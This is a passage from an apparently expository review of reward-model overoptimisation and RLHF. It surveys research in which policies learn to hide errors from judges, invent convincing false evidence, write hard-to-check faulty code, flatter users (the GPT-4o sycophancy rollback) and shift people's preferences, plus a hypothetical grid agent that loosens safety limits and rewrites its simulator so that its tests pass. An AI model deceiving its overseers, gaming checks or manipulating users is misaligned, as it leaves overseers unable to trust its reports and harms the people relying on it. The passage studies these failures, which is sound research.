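This version requires an oracle, a source that supplies the true value of any answer. In the example, the corrected score is the average of the learned score and the true value. FPO with an oracle therefore gives the policy direct information about the true objective, as well as accounting for the policy's influence on the reward model.

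A second version, called lookahead, needs no oracle when choosing answers. It compares an answer's scores under the two latest reward models. If refitting lowered the score, the earlier model probably overrated the answer, and the newer one may still overrate it. Lookahead therefore lowers the score further, and it raises scores that went up after refitting.

### Toy experiments and the size of the reward model

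In the simplest experiment, an action was a list of 50 numbers, and true value peaked when three of them were 2 and the rest were zero. The reward model was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which cannot represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training moved the policy further from zero on the numbers that should have been zero, and true value fell. FPO with an oracle ended close to the best action.

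The result of this experiment depended heavily on the oracle. At the best action, ‖∇r‖² is 12 and γ was 0.1, so the corrected score weights the true value by 1.2 and the learned score by −0.2, which means the policy was by then optimising the true value almost directly.

Another experiment used a neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. Each of 4,000 rounds added five judged actions, and the network trained on the latest 50. Ordinary training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while FPO with an oracle reached it.

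Two ordinary changes also largely prevented the collapse. Developers can use a larger reward model, with 256 units in each layer, or keep every past judgement, which let even the small network guide the policy close to the best action. Keeping just the latest 500 judgements, which covered only the last 100 rounds, did not reliably help. The small network's failure therefore came at least partly from losing old data, which developers can avoid without FPO.

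The researchers also checked the convexity assumption, which failed at all 81 points they examined during training. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). This supports the simplification, but the full formula has no firm justification where the loss is not convex.

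### A test on a small language model

Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds, with and without an FPO correction. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the oracle and supplied the preferences for refitting the reward model. A different model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

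| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with oracle against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Lookahead is the version that developers could use, but the evidence for it is weak. Its advantage over ordinary training has a one-sided *p*-value of 0.029, or about 0.06 two-sided, and each method had only one training run. Lookahead did estimate the reward model's errors well, agreeing with the oracle about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer written during training.

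The larger gain with an oracle is hard to interpret, because the oracle preferred whichever answer had the higher average probability per token under the frozen model, whether or not it was truthful. The win rates therefore do not show whether FPO optimised its training objective better than ordinary training did. Some of the gain may also come from caution. The Qwen judge had instructions to penalise confident false statements, and in the published examples the policy trained with an oracle sometimes declined to answer, including when asked whether common vaccines permanently modify DNA, a question the ordinary policy answered correctly.

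The reward model also had little room to improve, because the researchers froze all but its final layer. Refitting could reweight existing features but not create new ones. Larger tests would need to train the whole reward model, especially since the toy experiments suggest that a more capable one might avoid much of the collapse.

### Larger models and better features

A network's representation is the set of features it computes from an answer before scoring it. When the right feature is missing, changing the representation may help more than further refitting.

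A larger network can represent more features, but does not necessarily learn the right ones. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, steadily increasing the reward model's size helped only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger reward model matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the behaviour the policy then produced. Gauthier and colleagues found a clearer benefit, possibly because their reward model kept receiving judgements of the current policy's actions. A larger network may therefore be most useful when combined with exploration, since new judgements can correct the features it learns.

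People can also supply a missing feature. The itch-scratching reward model received the measurements it needed, including the tool's position and force, but failed even with more data and a larger network. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a feature recording whether the robot had scratched successfully. They suspect the network relied on simple correlations that held throughout a run and so missed a rule that combined several measurements. This remedy requires someone to know which feature is missing.

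*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a method for learning the separation instead. The method divides the network's representation of an answer into one part for features that determine its quality and another for irrelevant attributes, such as length or flattery. The score depends only on the first part. A second output predicts the reward from the irrelevant attributes, and training adjusts the representation to make this prediction fail. The paper reports more robust reward models and better RLHF results on mathematics and dialogue. But if length and quality always rise together in the comparisons, the method may still need new judgements of answers in which they do not.

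### Human-like representations

A representation also determines how a judgement of one answer affects the scores of others. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) studies whether systems learn values faster and more safely when their judgements of similarity match people's. It measures this representational alignment by the rank correlation between a system's similarity ratings and people's.

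Suppose people rate stealing candy at −1 and stealing a bicycle at −2, and an agent must predict their rating for stealing a wallet. If the two known thefts have similarity *c* to each other, and each has similarity *s* to stealing a wallet, a standard method predicts

s × (−1 − 2) / (1 + c)

With *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the agent predicts −1.2. If it underestimates *s* as 0.1, it predicts −0.2, so it is more likely to try stealing a wallet. If it underestimates *c* by the same amount, it predicts −1.8, which is a smaller error and makes it more cautious. Wynn and colleagues likewise find that errors in the similarity between old and new actions matter more than errors in the similarity among old ones.

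They tested the idea on 50 short descriptions of actions that people had rated for morality from 0 to 100. They obtained similarity ratings for the actions from 16 text-embedding models and four GPT models, and gave each set of ratings to a simple learning agent that could not change them. At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose an action by Thompson sampling and received a noisy version of people's rating. It learned from 25 actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

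Agents with more human-like similarities earned higher ratings and chose fewer actions rated below 50, both while learning and on the new actions. The experiment isolates the effect of the representation fairly well, because each language model contributed only its similarity ratings. The researchers also corrupted an ideal set of similarities in more than 2,300 simulated runs. Performance worsened as representational alignment fell, and below a certain level the agents did worse than a baseline that used no similarities.

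The same pattern held for ten human values, including honesty and fairness, with one partial exception. When agents learned how difficult people found each action, human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on a person's own abilities. In a control test, the reward was the number of characters in the description, and human-like similarities were no longer the best choice. A representation that helps a system learn values may therefore work poorly for other tasks.

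These early results come from a small set of actions rated by English-speaking internet users in the United States. They suggest that a better representation could reduce the number of judgements needed and the harm done while collecting them. But the agents chose from short lists of ordinary actions that people had already rated, so the study did not test whether human-like similarities would stay reliable under strong optimisation.

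## When the feedback is wrong or preferences are not settled

Exploration fits a reward model to what judges approve of. If judges approve of answers that are bad for them, more exploration means the reward model more reliably gives those answers high scores. Gold-model experiments exclude this problem by design.

Random mistakes average out over many judgements, but systematic ones do not, and more data can make the wrong ranking more certain. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring an answer with invented statistics to a plain, correct one. After five comparisons, there is a 32% chance that most of them favour the correct answer. That chance falls to 15% after 25 comparisons and 2% after 101.

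Wider exploration can also find answers that judges overrate. In the earlier example with five answers, an optimistic bonus led the system to test D, which judges then rated above C. If the judges had been wrong, the system would have given a worse answer than C every time, and asking the same judges again would not have revealed the error.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Careful, honest judges can still be wrong about what they did not see. Charlie Steiner recalls in *Goodhart: Endgame*, a post on AI alignment, that people in the project by Christiano and colleagues tried to train a robot to pick up a ball. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked the same as picking it up. More clips from that camera would not have revealed the difference.

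Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. They assume that a judge sees an observation *o*, forms a belief about what might have happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that depend only on events, standard RLHF then learns this value for a course of events *s*, up to a constant:

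G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over every course of events *s′* that the judge considers possible. G is the true value of *s′*, and B is the probability that the judge gives to *s′* after seeing *o(s)*. The policy therefore maximises how good its work looks to the judge.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log, which is all the judge sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because it is harder to fix. A success looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. An empty log means the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure.

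| Action | True value | Judged value if the judge gives a hidden failure 10% | Judged value if the judge gives it 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −4.8 |
| Install and show errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The trusting judge values an empty log at −0.6, so hiding errors looks best. Hiding them stops being an advantage only when the judge's suspicion exceeds two thirds.

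A judge who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example from Lang and colleagues, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the judge takes this as a sign that the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the judge would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better by making the judge overestimate its work more. They call the second overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value so that the judge underestimates its work less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan next steps.

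They prove that when RLHF and the true objective favour different policies, the policy that RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures. A policy's judged value minus its true value equals the judge's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the RLHF policy than for the truly best policy, because the RLHF policy has a higher judged value and a lower true value. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, its average underestimate smaller, or both. The same argument applies to DPO.

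Repeated rounds of feedback help only if judges find out what the policy does. Once the assistant always hides errors, every empty log means a failed installation. A judge who knew this would value hiding errors at 2, its true value, and the incentive to hide them would disappear. But the judge can't learn this from an empty log, so they have to learn it some other way.

### Allowing for what judges believe

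Developers could instead leave the judge's beliefs alone and correct for them when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases, with a learner that knew the judge's beliefs exactly. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although the theory suggests one of those successes was luck.

Even when the judge's beliefs are known, unlimited feedback may not be enough to identify the true objective. In the installation example, suppose a judge who sees a success thinks it equally likely that the assistant was showing or suppressing errors. The judge's choices reveal only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Both could be worth 10, or success with errors shown could be worth −10 and success with errors suppressed 30. A policy optimised for the second pair of values would hide errors. No learning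 algorithm can determine which pair is correct from the judge's comparisons alone. The problem here is the feedback rather than a misspecified reward model, since the model can represent the true objective.

A real judge's beliefs are also hard to specify, because they vary between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system. However, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided the feedback leaves no ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, a follow-up by Lang and Forré (2025), develops the general theory of such belief models. A more direct option is to fully inspect some outputs and combine the results with cheaper judgements of the rest.

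### Convincing answers that are no more correct

People can also misjudge an output they can see in full if they don't have enough time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training exploits such mistakes. In one task, a language model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Evaluators could write and run their own tests, and had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked.

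For the stories, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer-science students to judge outputs from before and after training.

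| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

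The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the errors. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

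Another round of feedback from these evaluators would probably have made the models that answered questions about stories worse. On the questions both versions got wrong, about two thirds of the new answers would have entered the training data marked as correct.

### A failed replication

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the original explanation of why the models learned to mislead. They found that the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they re-ran the original code, the policy gave the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the policy could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its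 score only by making its answers sound more convincing.

They then repeated the experiment with general preferences as the reward, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the newer model but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but not the whole difference between the two studies. A tight computing budget limited them to this one setting, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

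Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they hid the story from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long text either. Their paper mentions neither choice. The critics' case is weaker for the programming task, where the code truncated only about a third of the prompts. The critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

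The human evaluators had the stories, so the finding that trained models misled real people still stands, but it is uncertain how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The original set-up is a clear case of training in which neither the policy nor the reward model can determine which answers are correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

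### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is such a case. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

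Adding a useful signal, such as user ratings, can make a model more flattering. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It released the model over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see that the model was validating users' doubts, encouraging anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's instructions that night and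 began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The trial with users was a form of exploration, but it did not reveal the problem because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users liked a reply at the time. The expert testers came closer to identifying it because they judged the model by a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

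This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the company does not say how much of the change came from user ratings. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

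### Helping judges to see more

If judges approve bad outputs because they miss a flaw, other AI systems could help them find it. These systems can split a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer, or argue the opposite side in a debate.

In the installation example, suppose an assistant checks the computer and exposes some of the hidden failures, while the trusting judge still values an unexplained empty log at −0.6. Hiding errors no longer gives an advantage once the assistant exposes about 63% of hidden failures. If the judge scores every exposed attempt −20 instead of −6, exposing 18% is enough. An imperfect assistant can remove the incentive to hide errors, but only for tricks that it sometimes catches.

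Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested these aids on subtle errors that mislead people. In their own study, they tested one automatic detector, which uses the language model's internal activity to identify faulty programs. A similar detector had separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly in earlier work, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector Wen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF.

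Steiner compares resource-intensive checking to inspecting a whole pool before rewarding a dolphin for bringing in litter, so that the dolphin gains nothing by tearing the litter into pieces. Such checking works slowly, and it fails badly when people do not understand what the system is doing.

### Preferences that the system can change

Even full information would not settle what a system should optimise if a person's preferences can change, especially if the system can change them. Lambert points out that preferences drift even while people are labelling data, and depend on how a question is phrased. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a system's own actions change people's preferences.

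In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but would rate it at +100 once converted. Suppose doing nothing is worth zero and the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories for ten steps then scores −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. Converting him scores higher than doing nothing whenever the system plans over three or more steps.

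New judgements do not correct this, because the converted Bob sincerely prefers the conspiracies. Each round of feedback accurately reflects what he preferred at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the result lock-in and warn that periodically retraining the reward model may not end it.

Solving this problem seems to require deciding which of Bob's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing so and find a serious flaw in each. The table lists six of the rules.

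| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those held at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those held at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those held at the start | People cannot change their minds, and may end up miserable |
| Those people would have had without the system | The system cannot help people to improve on them |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
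| Every set the person could come to hold, each of which must rate the system no worse than inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues place ordinary RLHF in the second row because people judge an answer after reading it. By then, any effect the answer has on their opinion, through argument or flattery, has already happened.

Making the system plan less far ahead does not solve the problem either. A system that considers only the next step has no incentive to convert Bob, since conversion lowers its reward by 100 at first. But it will show people clickbait, which raises their interest now and lowers their trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait for that reason.

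Carroll and colleagues also observe that changing the story in an example while keeping the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Good teaching also changes what people want. The ratings therefore cannot show whether a change was legitimate, so someone has to judge that separately.

### Longer reflection

One answer is to rely on what people would want after more thought, with better information and fewer biases. A well-known example is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Carroll and colleagues put this approach in the fifth row of the table. Someone still has to decide what counts as good reflection, and a system that serves people's reflective preferences may still change them so that they no longer hold those preferences. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who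 would hate the life once he had it.

A modest version is to ask people for a second judgement some time later, much as OpenAI proposed with long-term satisfaction. The delay would catch flattery that users come to regret, but it would miss influence that they come to endorse. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly but feeling satisfied, so the later she is asked, the more favourably she would judge the assistant.

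Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and they think AI systems might learn similarly acceptable compromises.

### Whether there is a true objective to find

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts that ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that people have no single set of true values, even at one moment. A person is a physical system, and an observer must choose how to model that system before inferring preferences from it. The observer has to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake, what to do when a person's statements conflict, and how to extend the preferences to new situations.

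Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every day and always goes back to sleep until seven. They may want to get up at six but lack willpower, or they may want to sleep until seven and enjoy knowing there is an hour left. Models based on either explanation predict the same behaviour. A system that could only set alarms might do the same thing under both models, but one that could drag the sleeper out of bed would have to choose between them, and observing more of the same mornings would not help it choose.

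This difficulty is easy to miss in familiar cases of Goodhart's law. When dolphins tear up litter to earn more rewards, every sensible model of the trainers implies that the trainers did not want this. Steiner thinks speaking of true values is harmless in such cases. As optimisation moves the world away from familiar conditions, the models begin to diverge, and an outcome that is excellent under one may be terrible under another. Steiner calls this view Relative Goodhart because it involves comparing inferred values with one another instead of with a true standard.

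The experiments on over-optimisation still matter if Steiner is right, because they assume a fixed true objective, which is the easiest case for a learner, and proxies fail even then. Steiner's view does change what success would mean, since a system could aim for any of the values that observers might reasonably attribute to people instead of one exact target. Steiner finds this view more hopeful than the usual one for that reason.

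Steiner proposes that a system should choose among the models by learning how people wish to be modelled. The sleeper might say, "Treat the alarm as what I want and the snoozing as weakness." This is circular because the system needs some model of people to interpret what they say about models. Steiner accepts this and offers the idea as a way to describe failures, not as a method ready to build. It remains unclear how to elicit such wishes or use them to change a learning algorithm.

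Methods that limit optimisation partly meet this need, because they keep the world close to conditions in which the models agree. But they have too few settings to express most of what people might want to say about how a system interprets them. Steiner thinks imitating human reasoning would capture more, although a system that reasoned much faster or further than people might stop reflecting their values.

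Steiner's view also limits where exploration is useful. In very strange situations, Steiner argues, the idea of human preferences breaks down, so there is no hidden ideal for a system to discover. People asked to judge outputs from them would still give answers, and a reward model would still fit those answers, but they might depend mostly on the wording of the question. A commenter objected that a system cannot always stay on familiar ground, because the future will differ from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Steiner's proposal then depends on people having usable views about how a system should treat them in situations nobody has faced.

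## How much exploration would be enough, and what it costs

Exploration has limits even if people's preferences are settled and their judgements are always correct. People can make only so many judgements, and some outcomes do lasting harm before anyone can judge them.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that developers could not give a very capable system with a consequentialist objective enough information in advance to make it safe. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. Such objectives are attractive because a developer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A deontological objective instead scores the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people.

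### A definition of catastrophe

If an untrained neural network controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. Marklund and colleagues define the contemporary value as the expected true value of the best policy someone could choose with no information about the environment or people's preferences.

A system with an arbitrary objective is more dangerous if it understands its environment perfectly. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the whole world to do so. The primordial value is the expected true value when such a system maximises the best objective someone could choose with no information.

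They define performance as catastrophic if its expected true value falls below a safety threshold set between the primordial and contemporary values. They are thinking of cases where the gap is wide, because causing great damage requires competence. But the threshold can lie just below the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" may be only slightly worse than leaving things alone.

### The information a fixed proxy needs

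In their model, a designer fixes the proxy first. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. For the expected true value to reach a threshold *V*, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true objective:

(1/p) × [ V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε)) ]

The number *p* measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a fully informed system could bring it about in a given environment, and *p* is the largest average of this probability over possible environments. ε is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true value in that case. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that lands heads with probability ε.

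If *V* is 0.5 and ε is one in a million, the expression in brackets is about 9 bits, and the bound depends on *p* as follows.

| p | Least information needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 bits |
| 1 in a million | 9 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 9 billion bits (about 1.1 gigabytes) |

Making ε a million times smaller only about doubles these figures, but making *p* a million times smaller multiplies them by a million.

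A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so if comparisons were the only source of information, the table would also give the smallest number of comparisons that could be enough. But reward models usually also get information from the language models they start from, whose training text contains a lot about what people want.

### Where the bound comes from

Marklund and colleagues first prove a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe and, independently, one in a million is attainable. Policies are much safer than outcomes on average. If 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, a system that acts at random will usually do no harm.

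The proof sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one. The system will pick the outcome with the highest proxy score in the attainable group, so the proxy determines which outcome it would pick from each group.

If the proxy has no information about a group, its nominee has a one-in-a-million chance of being safe. Raising this probability to one half takes at least 9 bits of information about the group. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group does not help identify safe outcomes in another, so the proxy needs separate information about each, or 9 million bits in total. Having more information about some groups than others cannot reduce the total, because KL divergence is convex.

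The factor 1/*p* therefore measures how many safe outcomes the designer must identify so that at least one is likely to be attainable.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes make a serious blackout more likely. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes of data, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

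### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning one provides no information about the others. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next.

Independence matters because it makes the true objective contain an enormous amount of information. A proxy never needs more information than the true objective contains. If the true objective were one of 1,000 known functions, about 10 bits would identify it exactly, however small *p* was. Human preferences are surely more complicated than that, but they could still have patterns that reduce the information a proxy needs.

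Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. Outcomes in the same category have the same value, and the values of different categories are independent. The bound has the same form, but *p* now refers to bringing about any outcome in a category. They argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If every outcome in a category is attainable or none is, the category is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

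That argument works for narrow categories but not for broad ones. One exact sequence of readings from an energy grid is almost impossible to produce on purpose, but a capable system could nearly always produce some sequence in which the grid keeps running. If people cared only about broad categories, *p* would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to a few bits. The theorem is therefore most worrying if value depends on fine details that have no learnable pattern.

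The estimate in terabytes also calls for caution, because the bound depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome rather than describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, even if a full description would take terabytes. The number of bits needed approaches the length of the full description only if hardly any outcomes are safe.

Even where the bound's assumptions hold, meeting it is necessary but not sufficient. A proxy could contain billions of bits about people's taste in poetry but nothing about their need for electricity, so optimising it could still cause a blackout.

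### Limiting capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to a system with limited capabilities, a result they call Goldilocks' law. It assumes that the policies chosen without information all look equally good in advance, although some are really better than others. Then, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount, and a strength of optimisation at which the system does better than the contemporary value. When the proxy carries very little information, full optimisation would be catastrophic under the conditions of the earlier theorem, so a suitable amount of optimisation is better than either full optimisation or none.

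The proof uses a proxy equal to η times the true value plus independent random noise, where a small η means little information. The system optimises this proxy with a KL penalty of weight 1/λ, so a small λ means weak optimisation. When λ is small, the average true value changes by approximately λ times the covariance between the proxy and true value. The noise does not affect the covariance, so

gain ≈ λ × η × (variance of true value among the starting policies)

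This gain is positive whenever the starting policies differ in true value, but it can be tiny. For example, if their true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, the gain is about 0.002.

The theorem proves that a helpful proxy exists, but a given reward model may not be one. If a proxy were negatively correlated with true value among the starting policies, even slight optimisation would do harm. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best λ, so a developer would still need to check true quality as optimisation increases.

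### Updating the objective during use

Limiting capability also limits what a system can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest online learning of preferences as another possible remedy. The system would keep updating its proxy as it interacts with the designer and the environment. It could get feedback on its behaviour, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from the environment what the designer wants.

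They say that such a system should do better than one with a fixed proxy, and that the initial proxy would matter less. They do not prove that it would avoid catastrophe, because their theorems cover only a proxy fixed before the system learns about its environment. They leave open when continual updating would be enough. They note that a designer can usually correct a particular failure once someone has identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

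Their simple case suggests why updating might help, though the following calculation is inferred from their model and is not a result they give. Once the system knows which group is attainable, the designer no longer has to plan for the other 999,999. Naming a safe outcome in that group takes about 20 bits, whereas a fixed proxy needed 9 million bits for only a one-half chance of safety. Learning about the environment before asking about preferences removes the factor 1/*p*.

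Learning twenty bits can still take about a million questions on average if the designer can only say whether a proposed outcome is safe, because almost every answer will be no. If the designer can judge an outcome only after the system has brought it about, nearly all of those attempts will do harm. Online learning therefore works much better when judgements generalise and when people can make them in advance.

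### Whether adaptive questions raise the ceiling

The earlier logarithmic limit on gains from comparisons also assumes independent values. Aouad and colleagues proved it only for pairs chosen without regard to those values. The argument below, which is not in their paper, extends their proof to adaptive collection, where earlier results guide the choice of later pairs.

If the values of answers are independent, past comparisons provide no information about an answer that nobody has compared yet. The value of each new answer is a fresh draw from the same distribution. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, so the best answer found cannot be better on average than the best of 2*M* fresh draws, whether or not the system uses earlier results to choose what to compare next.

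Choosing comparisons adaptively can still bring the result closer to the ceiling. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, people compare every pair in a fixed set of answers, so most comparisons involve answers that have already lost. Comparing the current winner with a new answer each time is more efficient. The average gains below assume that people make 10,000 perfectly consistent comparisons and that every answer suits every prompt, where σ is the standard deviation of true value.

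| Method | Answers involved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair in a fixed set | 141 | 2.6σ |
| Compare each winner with a new answer | 10,001 | 3.9σ |
| Theoretical ceiling | At most 20,000 | 4.5σ |

The winner-stays method needs only 140 comparisons to match the gain from comparing every pair among 141 answers. It uses about 98% fewer labels but does not raise the maximum gain.

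The ceiling rises if people choose which answers to compare after seeing the prompt. When only 1% of answers suit a prompt, most comparisons made in advance are irrelevant to it, and the ceiling for 10,000 comparisons is 3.3σ. Using all 10,000 to compare suitable answers raises the ceiling to 4.5σ, but only for that prompt.

Adaptive questions can help far more when answers share structure. Suppose 1,000 versions of an answer differ only in length, and quality rises steadily up to one ideal length and then falls. Comparing two neighbouring lengths shows whether the ideal is longer or shorter. If each comparison halves the remaining range, ten are enough to find the best version. Choosing all ten comparisons in advance, spaced evenly across the range, would narrow it only to about 90 versions.

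Real answers clearly share some structure, since reward models make useful predictions about answers that nobody has judged. But a system can use that structure only if its reward model represents it correctly. If quality had two peaks instead of one, the halving method could settle on the lower one with high confidence.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

People can discard a bad answer from a language model, but a system that acts in the world may make a mistake it can't recover from. Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that environments are ergodic, meaning that the system can always get from any state to any other.

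Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens without that assumption. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is weak because an agent in an inescapable trap can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

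They prove that such an agent, with probability 1, will cause any given event unless the event stops being possible. The event can be the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", which here means that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost perfect reward forever.

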